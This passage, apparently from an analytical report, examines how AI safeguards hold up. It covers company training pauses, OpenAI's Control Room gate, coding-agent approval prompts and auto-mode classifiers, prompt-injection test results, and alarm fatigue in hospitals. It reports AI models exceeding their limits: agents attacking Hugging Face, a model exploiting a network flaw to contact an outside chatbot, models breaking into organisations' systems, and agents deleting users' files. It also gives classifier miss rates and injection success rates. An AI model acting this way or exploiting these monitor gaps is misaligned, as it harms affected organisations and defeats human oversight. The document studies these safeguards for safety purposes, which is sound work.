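Several events in 2026 went the other way. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until late August. The company also started to rewrite its *Preparedness Framework*. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's new monitoring needs about 20 percent more computing. That is a large and continuing demand on a company whose main constraint is often computing power.

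On 20 September, a model in training exploited a flaw in OpenAI's network settings and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's later post *Managing frontier AI risk*. When training resumed on 1 October, the models no longer had internet access.

Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved a release, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. As of 9 November, OpenAI's *Safety* page and its links listed two smaller models in the series, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, but not GPT-6.1 Astra. This is weak evidence that the model was still shelved, since such a list may be incomplete.

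Anthropic paused too, although it had dropped its general pledge to do so six months earlier. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it reported in August that it had stopped its external cybersecurity evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. It had recently disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests. Anthropic had clarified in April that it remained free to pause, and by version 3.4 it stated that it "would strongly consider pausing" even where its specific commitments didn't require it. But outsiders cannot hold a company to a pause it has only said it would consider, and the next decision may come when no incident is in the news.

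These cases show that competitive pressure doesn't always make a company loosen its requirements. According to РБК-Україна, OpenAI says it paused in September despite losing ground to competitors. Its pauses were short, but they affected its most valuable work when rivals could have overtaken it.

The incentive formula can explain the pauses as well as the loosening. A serious incident gives a company better evidence that *q* is not tiny and also raises *s*, because customers, courts and politicians start to pay attention. In November, California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports the state's allegations that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", and that OpenAI's culture puts growth ahead of safety. California has not yet proven these claims in court, but even the risk of losing such a case makes future accidents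 more expensive for the company. The pauses may also have hurt the companies less than it seems, because OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work in the same summer.

A safeguard that lasted through a quieter period is therefore the better evidence against steady erosion. Anthropic says it introduced its stronger protections against biological and chemical weapons in May 2025 at "reasonable costs" and has been improving them since. When it rewrote the policy in 2026, it promised to maintain or strengthen these protections whatever its competitors do. Some of those competitors had adopted similar filters, which would have reduced the disadvantage of keeping them. This suggests that companies can keep a safeguard for at least a year or so if its costs are reasonable and rivals have something comparable, though the evidence comes from the company's own account.

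### After the pauses

OpenAI kept tightening some requirements after its training resumed. Eight days after the September incident, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document a frontier model's safety before they continue a reinforcement learning run, in which the model learns from rewards. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called that standard "aspirational", and a safety case is much weaker than a machine-checked proof. Still, in November the company was keeping the process even though it slows releases, IT之家 reports.

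In the same month, OpenAI introduced Control Room, which resembles a proof gate more closely. The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes how it works. Each research job has its own identifier, and the software that runs the model must get permission from Control Room before it produces an answer. If someone stops the job, Control Room refuses permission, and the model stops producing output within 35 seconds. Any job in which a model acts as an agent needs an approved safety justification. Control Room doesn't require a proof, and its permission covers a whole job rather than each action.

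If Control Room fails, all requests to the models stop until it works again. This rule already covered research on frontier models in November, and OpenAI planned to extend it to the rest within days. Gatekeeper's documented default does the opposite and lets requests through when the checker is unavailable. OpenAI chose the more disruptive setting just after seeing what its models could do without it.

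Another promise weakened over the same period. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of the pledge. One of the four, Apollo Research, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

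The evaluators will still see far more than outsiders normally do, including unreleased models and training data, and OpenAI calls this a first phase. Zvi acknowledges that it could lead to fuller access. He also notes that nobody forced OpenAI to accept any evaluators. ITPro, however, attributes the move to political pressure and the voluntary accord that OpenAI and other companies signed at the White House in September. If ITPro is right, the arrangement may depend on that pressure continuing.

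Two months is too short to test Rasmussen's prediction, which is about what happens when people stop thinking about the last accident. Control Room may provide a better test in a few years. It will probably break down eventually on an ordinary day and stop research across the company for hours, even though no model has done anything wrong. Someone will then suggest letting the models run without it until the engineers have fixed it.

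## What has happened to approval prompts in deployed coding agents?

Many AI coding agents stop and ask the user for approval before they run a command or change a file. Programmers who use these agents already decide every day whether to wait for this safeguard or work without it. They can read the request, approve it unread, or change the settings so that the agent stops asking.

Approval prompts are the widely used safeguard most similar to a proof gate. With both, the agent proposes an action that doesn't run until something outside the agent accepts it. Unlike a proof checker, a person who approves commands is prone to approval fatigue. But with either safeguard, people choose which actions need acceptance and what happens after a refusal. Approval prompts show how people make those choices when a safeguard keeps interrupting them.

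### How users loosened the prompts

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, whose agent Claude Code used to ask for approval by default before it ran commands or changed files. In March 2026, *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 percent of prompts. By August the share was 97 percent, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

An approval rate this high doesn't prove that users stopped reading. If 10 in 10,000 commands are unsafe, as in the earlier example of false refusals, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent. The rejection rate fell by more than half between the two posts, but that may be because newer models proposed fewer bad commands. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39 percent of Claude Code's plans, and takes this as a sign that they review plans more carefully than commands. Anthropic may be right, but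 users also reject safe plans because they want the program designed differently.

Users' settings are better evidence. As of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Five percent allowed every shell command, and another 43 percent allowed any program in a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers practically equivalent. If these are shares of all active users, as they seem to be, nearly everyone who wrote a rule allowed almost everything. The share of users with a rule was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts switched off.

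This is exception creep by individual users. A programmer whose agent runs the same Python tests dozens of times a day has a good reason to exempt Python, but the exemption also covers a Python program that deletes files. Users could add these exemptions without anyone else approving them or checking that the exempted commands were safe. Anthropic's default setting still required approval, but it applied to fewer commands as users added exemptions.

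Programmers report the same habits. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who use various coding agents and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. About 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent said they skim them, and 21 percent said they approve by default. A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another said that, when asked to deliver within three hours, they would read nothing and just test the result.

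The respondents were volunteers describing their own behaviour, and people probably overstate how carefully they read. Still, 77 percent said they look more closely when an agent requests permission to write, delete or gain extra privileges, which suggests that they save their attention for riskier actions. Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approvals as a preference, since they may only reflect tiredness or a deadline. Software that learned from past clicks what to allow would then permanently allow actions that a user had approved only because they were tired or rushed.

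### From a person to a classifier

Anthropic responded by adding auto mode to Claude Code, in which a language model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Actions that only read files, and edits inside the project folder, run without review. Nearly everything else goes to the model, along with the user's requests. The model first makes a quick judgement that leans towards blocking, then reasons at length only about the actions it flagged. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

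After a refusal, a coding agent can usefully look for another way to do the task, but this can leave people unsure what their refusal achieved. One programmer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex then stopped asking and carried on working, and the programmer could not tell whether it still respected the limits. A proof gate would remove that doubt for any limit in its specification, because the agent would need a proof for the alternative action too.

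In March, Anthropic offered auto mode mainly to people who were already skipping the prompts. It called the change "arguably a regression" for someone who reviewed every action carefully. On 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans and stopped charging those users for the extra computing. On 22 October, it announced that it would extend this default to most of its Claude apps the following week.

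The change came more slowly for large companies. In August, auto mode was still optional on the Enterprise plan and for customers who reach Claude through the API or a cloud provider. Anthropic planned to make it the default for them within about a month, but in its October update it was still promising to email Enterprise administrators before the change. Administrators can set the mode for their whole organisation or switch auto mode off.

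Claude Code applied the new default only to users who had never chosen a mode, so it did not automatically reach the people who had taken the biggest risks by turning prompts off. They would see at most one question about switching. The change therefore first affected people who still saw prompts, although in March Anthropic had recommended auto mode chiefly to those who didn't. But many people who still saw prompts had exempted most commands from them. Auto mode ignores such broad exemptions, so it reviews many of these users' commands that nobody was reviewing before.

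### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic's main evidence for the change is an experiment with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research company. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the research company replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The dangerous command did not run, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic compared the answers with auto mode's decisions on the same commands.

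| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6 percent of the commands and auto mode caught 89 percent. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 percent. This is hardly better than auto mode alone, because the testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed.

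Testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands also fell, from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate did not change. The decline looks like approval fatigue, though it might partly reflect which testers reached 50 prompts. Unless the timing of the dangerous command was random for each tester, people who click quickly could be overrepresented among the late cases. Fatigue within the session cannot be the main reason for the poor overall result, because even fresh testers missed about five dangerous commands out of six. They may have arrived with a habit of approving prompts, failed to understand the commands, or not cared much about a project that wasn't theirs.

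A developer guarding their own company's database would have more reason to pay attention, and nobody knows how much better they would do. Anthropic also paid for the study and sells the product, and both it and its customers gain when agents run longer without stopping. It reports that team and enterprise users of auto mode ship about 25 percent more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. Enthusiastic programmers may be quicker to adopt auto mode, so the mode may not have caused the whole difference. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Anthropic's set of customer stories, adds that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. At the robotics company Nuro, one agent produced three pull requests while working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m., when no one would have been awake to answer its prompts.

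Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of auto mode sessions. But users chose their own mode, and some switch to manual approval when the work is dangerous. Vorwerck describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto, Chad Kunsman, who does this whenever he works on production systems. If many people do the same, manual sessions would contain more serious accidents even if both kinds of review worked equally well.

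Simon Willison, a programmer who often writes about AI agent security, readily believes the main result. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not keep an agent safe. But he notes that auto mode allowed 11 percent of dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation, especially of Anthropic's claims about attackers who hide instructions in the material an agent reads.

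### How often the classifier is wrong

Anthropic published error rates for auto mode in March, from three sets of actions.

| Actions tested | Number | Error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | Harmless action blocked | 0.4% |
| Real cases in which Claude overstepped its instructions | 52 | Dangerous action allowed | 17% |
| Invented attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Dangerous action allowed | 5.7% |

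The 17 percent miss rate is the most relevant figure for everyday accidents and also the least certain. It is based on about 9 misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent.

Anthropic could have missed fewer dangerous actions by accepting more friction. The quick first judgement alone allowed only 6.6 percent of the 52 real dangerous actions, but it blocked 8.5 percent of harmless ones. Adding the slower second judgement cut needless blocks by a factor of about 20 but let through more than twice as many dangerous actions. Accepting more misses to reduce friction is defensible for a tool that people can switch off when it annoys them. A proof either passes the check or doesn't, so the operator of a proof gate would have to reduce friction by changing the rules around it.

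In the earlier example, 10 of 10,000 calls were unsafe, and a proof gate refused all 10 along with about 300 safe ones. A classifier with the March error rates would block about 8 of the unsafe calls and 40 safe ones. It would let through about two more unsafe calls than the proof gate but make about 260 fewer needless refusals. Many operators would accept that trade for code changes they can undo, but fewer would accept it for bank transfers.

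How often the classifier blocks actions shows little about whether it is useful. Gusto found that about 10 percent of its sessions included at least one block, and Anthropic presents this as evidence that auto mode is "doing real work". But with a false alarm rate of 0.4 percent, a session of 26 harmless tool calls has a 10 percent chance of at least one block. Gusto's figure shows that interruptions are rare, but to judge the classifier's usefulness, Gusto would need to check how many of the blocks were correct.

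Since March, Apollo Research, an outside company that tests AI systems for safety, has tested the classifier by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened auto mode in response, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 percent. Part of the test used attacks Anthropic had never seen, so the improvement did not come only from memorising examples.

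Another test included OpenAI's Codex, which has its own automated mode called Auto-review. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 scenarios, ten times each, in which hidden instructions were meant to make the agent do something harmful.

| Agent | Attacks that succeeded without automated review | With automated review |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, latest models | 0.09% on average | 0% |
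| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

These results reflect the underlying models more than auto mode, because Claude resisted nearly every attack even without a reviewer. OpenAI's automated reviewer provides better evidence that such review helps, since it stopped about 70 percent of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The comparison between the companies is less reliable. Anthropic paid for it, and the testers used their own browser tools instead of the companies', which removed the safeguards built into those tools. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

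Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. To follow this advice, each user has to notice that the work has become dangerous and remember to change the mode.

### Damage reports from several agents

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence of what goes wrong, drawn from 290 public reports about coding agents that misused files. ("YOLO mode" is slang for letting an agent run without approvals.) Of the 290 reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 describe a weakness with no known damage yet. Claude Code accounts for 97 reports, Codex for 61 and GitHub's Copilot for 28. These counts don't show which agent is safest, because popular products attract more reports.

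Problems with human review contributed to 105 of the 290 cases. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information to judge, usually because it showed a command but not what the command would do to the files. A few cases had both problems. A quarter to a third of the 105 cases would probably have happened to attentive users as well. The reports can't show how often agents cause damage, because people don't report sessions in which nothing went wrong. They also end in March 2026, before auto mode became the default.

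Coding agents differ in which actions require approval. In the versions that Zhong and colleagues examined, Claude Code and Copilot asked before their file-editing tools changed the user's project, while Codex did not ask. Codex instead ran shell commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files a command can reach. If a command failed, Codex could offer to rerun it outside the sandbox. Zhong and colleagues found that repeated offers push users to disable the sandbox. Users can thus lose patience with a safeguard that has few prompts, just as they can with one that has many, if it often blocks legitimate work.

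A sensible exemption can stay in place after it is no longer needed. In one report, a user of Cursor, another coding agent, turned off its file-deletion protection so that it could clean up duplicates. The agent later deleted 90 percent of the project.

Zhong and colleagues propose asking users for approval less often and later. Their system, YoloFS, holds back an agent's changes to files until the user has reviewed and accepted them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and users had to answer fewer prompts. In 11 other tasks, a command had a hidden harmful side effect. The agents noticed and reversed it in 8 of these, and in the other 3 the changes were still waiting for the user's decision. This works for files because a computer can keep the old version, but it can't undo a password leak or a payment, and YoloFS still has to ask before an agent reads sensitive files.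 The ability to undo mistakes can therefore remove the need for proof before many ordinary actions, but few high-stakes ones.

### Rules that people write for themselves

People who tire of answering the same question could answer it once in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages, went beyond the assigned task.

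One group approved or refused every action. In another, a model let some actions through and people decided on the rest. People in the last group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something and reading private information.

| Group | People | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
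| Approved every action | 34 | 18.0 | 60% |
| Model decided first | 44 | 10.0 | 54% |
| Wrote their own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 40% |

People who wrote rules blocked unrequested actions least often. The difference from the group asked to approve every action is statistically reliable, but the difference from the group with the model could be due to chance. The rule writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most decisions until the action came up, and then they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. They had explicitly approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that ran. The 16 "never" rules blocked every action they covered.

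In the middle group, the weak point was human approval. The model had flagged all seven unrequested actions, but people then approved 46 percent of them. A proof gate would have the same problem if a manager could override its refusals, because flagging a bad action does little good if the person reviewing it usually approves it.

In the experiment, ordinary people given 18 decisions in plain language stopped 60 percent of the actions they hadn't asked for, which suggests that 13.6 percent is not a fixed limit on human attention. Those actions were milder and much easier to understand than shell commands, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The stakes were also imaginary, and Yan recruited some of the rule writers later rather than assigning everyone at random. Still, people seem to do better when they face few questions and understand each one.

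### How many questions a person can handle

There may even be a point beyond which more human review makes an agent less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 actions of coding agents and a reviewer who gets tired. If the reviewer has already handled *ℓ* requests and can manage *C* of them before tiring, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*))

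A simulation compared different shares of an agent's actions sent to a reviewer, with the riskiest sent first and the rest running automatically. The simulated reviewer had a capacity of 25 requests and caught every dangerous action up to that point. The share caught then fell by 2 percentage points with each further request, reaching 20% at the 65th and staying there.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to send | Dangerous actions that run at that share | Dangerous actions that run if the reviewer sees everything |
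|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan states that this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve and is not a finding about real people. Two thirds of the actions counted as dangerous, whereas nearly all requests in real work are harmless, so the best share to send to the reviewer would probably be very different. Turan also assumes that the reviewer is perfect at the start of the day, but Anthropic's fresh testers missed most dangerous commands.

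The simulation helps show which part of the argument depends on fatigue. A proof checker doesn't tire, so *r* stays at 1 and the safest policy is to send it every action. An operator therefore can't justify exempting actions from a proof gate by saying that the checker is overloaded. But the people who deal with its false refusals do tire, and having fewer of them to handle could improve their decisions.

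*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the harm goes beyond fatigue, because people who mostly supervise agents gradually lose the skills they need to judge the agents' work. The paper takes this idea from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that automation leaves operators out of practice for the rare moments when they are needed. It also warns of a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, agents may learn to produce requests that discourage scrutiny.

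This is a position paper, and much of its evidence on lost skills comes from other uses of automation and AI, such as writing essays. Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns pages to evaluate while an agent asks for permission to act, and because agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Their argument is plausible, but no one has yet followed the same programmers for years to see whether their judgement declines.

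Some of the remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose could be tested now. A company could plant known errors among an agent's requests to see whether its reviewers catch them, as Anthropic's experiment did, but during normal work. It could also make sure whoever approves an action doesn't benefit if it goes through. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers may misuse the results. The same methods would suit the staff who handle a proof gate's refusals.

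### Erosion or replacement?

The history of Claude Code's approval prompts can be read in two ways. One is that users weakened a safeguard with exemptions until the vendor stopped asking for approval by default, as the erosion prediction implies. The other is that the safeguard had never worked well, and the vendor replaced it with a better one.

Users seem to have weakened the approval requirement through their own changes. They exempted whole classes of commands to save time, and there is no sign that they first checked whether this was safe. The new default, auto mode, looks more like a replacement for the prompts. If dangerous commands are equally common in all sessions, and people caught 13.6 percent of them in the three quarters of sessions that started with prompts, the old arrangement stopped about 10 percent of all dangerous commands. Exemptions would lower that figure. If auto mode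 catches 89 percent in those same sessions and the rest stay unprotected, the total rises to 67 percent. Even if real developers caught 60 percent, the old arrangement would have stopped only 45 percent. The only users who clearly lost protection are those who reliably catch more than auto mode does and had not exempted anything important.

The classifier that replaced the prompts offers no proof, though. The 89 percent is an average for one set of commands and one version of the classifier, and it could change with the next model or a more determined attacker. People may also find it hard to tell if it does. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), an international statement of research priorities, warns that when developers use AI to oversee AI, people may struggle to verify the oversight.

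Users have also begun to adjust the classifier's settings. At the health company Garner Health, teams that work on the company's most valuable technology have learned to make the classifier more or less permissive, according to Vorwerck. Some customers have made it stricter, for example by stopping it from approving messages to other people. It is too early to say whether users will mostly loosen or tighten it once auto mode starts to interfere with their deadlines.

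A company that wanted to replace a proof gate with a classifier could not directly reuse Anthropic's argument for auto mode, which rests on how many dangerous commands people missed. A sound proof checker misses nothing that its specification and world model cover. The company would have to argue from cost, unless it had already loosened the gate. In the earlier payment company example, three reasonable-looking changes left the gate covering 23 percent of the money at risk. A classifier that reviewed every payment and caught 83 percent of the bad ones would probably prevent more losses than that gate. Managers could then truthfully call the switch an improvement, even though the original rule had protected more than either.

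## What did frequent alarms do to controls in hospitals, software and industrial plants?

Approval prompts for coding agents are only a few years old, but hospitals, browser makers and refineries have decades of experience with warnings that mostly turn out to be unimportant. People who receive many such warnings tend to respond less to all of them, including the serious ones, which is known as alarm fatigue.

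People can ignore most alarms because they only give a warning, whereas a proof gate blocks the action. But some hospitals also use software that blocks dangerous prescriptions, which doctors call a hard stop. A hard stop is more like a proof gate than any alarm is.

### Why people stop responding

Habituation means that a person no longer notices a sound or message because it has become so familiar. Overload means that warnings arrive faster than the person can deal with them. People may also deliberately ignore a warning because it has nearly always been wrong. These causes need different remedies. A new sound may help against habituation, and fewer warnings against overload, but people who have stopped trusting a warning need evidence that it has become more accurate.

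Checking a warning, like keeping a proof gate, is worthwhile only if the loss it prevents on average outweighs the burden. If one warning in 100 is real, checking is worthwhile only when it can prevent a loss more than 100 times the burden of the check. A stopped heart meets that condition, but a minor drug interaction may not. Ignoring minor warnings therefore does little harm as long as people can tell them from serious ones. If all warnings look or sound the same, people who have learned to ignore the common ones will ignore the rare serious one too.

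Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tried to separate these causes in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. They analysed about 1.3 million reminders (for example, to give a vaccine or order a test) and 326,000 drug warnings that 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York received over three and a half years.

Clinicians who saw more patients accepted reminders about as often as those who saw fewer, so a heavy workload alone did not explain the refusals. But the acceptance rate was 30 percent lower for each additional reminder per visit, and 10 percent lower for each 5-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient.

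Some of that 30 percent may reflect limited time rather than declining attention. If a doctor always acts on one reminder per visit, an increase from the median of 3.2 reminders to 4.2 lowers the acceptance rate by 24 percent.

Ancker and colleagues found little sign of habituation. Acceptance peaked early and then declined for only one of six new reminders. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and patients who came in late in the season had often been vaccinated elsewhere. Six reminders are too few to rule out habituation, and the paper cites a trial in which responses to a different kind of alert fell from about 50 to 35 percent over 36 weeks.

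Overriding repeated drug warnings looks more like a reasoned choice. After clinicians overrode a warning once, they overrode 99.9 percent of its repeats for the same patient, because they had already made the decision and saw no reason to reconsider it.

A reasoned choice to ignore warnings may not feel like fatigue. One clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* reported no fatigue because the alerts were so ineffective that staff did not rely on them. A company that asks its staff whether they are tired of warnings could therefore be reassured by people who ignore them.

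### 187 alarms per bed per day

In March 2013, researchers recorded every alarm from the patient monitors in five intensive care units at a university hospital in San Francisco. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) reports 2.56 million alarms from 461 patients in 31 days. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 a day for each occupied bed. At that rate, a nurse looking after two patients would have heard one about every four minutes.

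Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 alarms about abnormal heart rhythms and found that 88.8 percent were false. One patient, whose heart signal was weak in some of the monitor's readings, accounted for 45 percent of the alarms. But even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80 percent of the other patients' alarms were false too. According to *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems*, other research has found that 86 to 99.5 percent of alarms from such monitors are false.

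The most urgent alarms were hardly more reliable. The monitors gave the same continuous triple beep for three conditions that can kill within minutes.

| Alarm | Number | False |
|---|---|---|
| Heart has stopped (asystole) | 792 | 67% |
| Ventricular fibrillation | 158 | 32% |
| Ventricular tachycardia | 3,861 | 87% |
| All three | 4,811 | 82% |

Many of the true alarms did not need a response either. One patient had 334 true episodes of ventricular tachycardia, and an implanted device ended each of them. Of the other 3,527 alarms for this condition, only 12 marked an episode that lasted at least 30 seconds, the usual threshold for treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening. A nurse who responded to all of these alarms would have found an emergency about once in 300 times. People will not trust a separate sound for top-tier alarms if those alarms are usually wrong.

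Better settings would have prevented many of the alarms. One patient's heart rate averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute, and the alarm limit was 130. A lasting irregular rhythm also kept setting off a second alarm. Together with other causes, these problems produced 211 alarms an hour for six days. Drew and colleagues point out that the nurse could have raised the limit to 150 and silenced the rhythm alarm for this patient. Loosening a rule in this way removes little protection.

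In another case, the hospital had added a sound to a monitor message that was silent by default. The message indicated a heart rhythm that needs no treatment in hospital. The alarm went off 4,361 times that month, and 95 percent of those alarms were false.

Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not measure how nurses responded to them. To illustrate the consequences, they describe a death in 2010 at a prestigious medical centre. The monitor had repeatedly sounded alarms for a low heart rate before the patient's heart stopped, but nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing the alarms. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

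The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, issued a national alert about medical alarms in 2013. It had received reports of 98 alarm-related incidents between January 2009 and June 2012, and 80 of them ended in death. Alarm fatigue was only one of the causes. In other incidents, staff had switched an alarm off or set it wrongly, or could not hear it from where they were working.

These deaths show that missed alarms can kill, but not how much each additional alarm raises the risk. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that nobody has established the strength of that relationship and that researchers do not agree on how to measure alarm fatigue.

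### Most overrides may be right

Drug warnings provide better evidence of how people respond, because the software records each decision. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 papers and found that clinicians overrode 49 to 96 percent of drug safety warnings, though it adds that the overrides may often be justified.

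*Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* covers 38,409 warnings between 2019 and 2021 that software at a large teaching hospital had classed as very severe. Doctors overrode 88.2 percent of them, but when pharmacists reviewed overrides, they recommended a change in only 3.2 percent of cases. One combination of blood thinners caused half of the warnings, and the software often did not account for patient details that would have made a warning unnecessary.

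The doctors in that hospital were mostly correcting the software's mistakes when they overrode its alerts. The danger is that the few overridden alerts that warranted a change look the same in the records as the rest. A proof gate's few correct refusals would be similarly hard to find among the false ones.

In *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts*, van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2008) found it problematic to turn off commonly overridden warnings across a whole hospital, because doctors differed in their drug knowledge and departments differed in how closely they monitored patients. A warning that is useless in a department that measures drug levels every day can be important in one that doesn't. Similarly, one team's record of harmless overrides is poor evidence for exempting a whole company from a proof gate.

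### Do tiers protect the most serious warnings?

If people ignore serious warnings because they look like trivial ones, sorting warnings by severity should help. Partners, a group of hospitals and clinics around Boston, introduced such a system in 2001. *Presenting Drug Drug Interaction Alerts to Clinicians According to Severity Level* (Paterno, 2006) describes its three tiers. For the most dangerous drug combinations, the software made the clinician cancel one of the two. A moderate warning interrupted the clinician, who could override it by giving a reason. A minor one appeared as a line of text that needed no response.

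*Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two academic hospitals over the same year. Both used the same service to detect dangerous drug combinations, but only one sorted its warnings into tiers by severity. At the other, every warning interrupted the doctor in the same way, according to AHRQ's *Impact of Tiering on Inpatient DDI Alerts* (2007). Across the 71,350 warnings studied, doctors accepted 29 percent at the hospital with tiers and 10 percent at the hospital without.

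Doctors accepted 100 percent of the most severe warnings where the software had a hard stop, and 34 percent where it did not. The 100 percent shows that a hard stop works as long as it exists, but not that doctors paid more attention, because the software gave them no way to refuse. The 34 percent is more informative because those doctors had a choice, and they overrode two thirds of the warnings about combinations that the experts thought nobody should ever prescribe.

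The moderate warnings are the better test of attention because doctors at both hospitals could override them. Doctors accepted 29 percent of these warnings at the hospital with tiers and 10 percent at the hospital without. *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates* attributes the difference to less alert fatigue, since tiers meant fewer interruptions. That is plausible, but the hospitals also had different staff and ordering software, and nobody assigned the tiers at random.

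Even without tiers, doctors accepted severe warnings more than three times as often as moderate ones, so at least some doctors still read the warnings and judged their content. In an outpatient study described in Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week*, however, clinicians were only slightly more likely to accept a high-severity warning than a milder one.

Brigham and Women's Hospital, a Partners hospital, unintentionally reversed the experiment in May 2015, when its clinics replaced their own record system with a commercial one from Epic. Wright, Aaron and colleagues (2018) report in *Reduced Effectiveness of Interruptive Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* that the new system could not be configured for hard stops or for drug interaction warnings that did not interrupt. It kept three tiers, but only their colours, icons and labels differed. Interrupting warnings rose from about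 2 to 11 per 100 prescriptions.

| Setting | Severe warnings accepted | Moderate warnings accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital without tiers, 2004–05 | 34% | 10% |
| Hospital with tiers, 2004–05 | 100% (hard stop) | 29% |
| Brigham clinics, old system | 100% (hard stop) | 29.3% |
| Brigham clinics, first six months of new system | 8.4% | 7.5% |
| New system, six months before hiding minor warnings | 9.1% | 6.9% |
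| New system, six months after hiding minor warnings | 12.7% | 9.2% |

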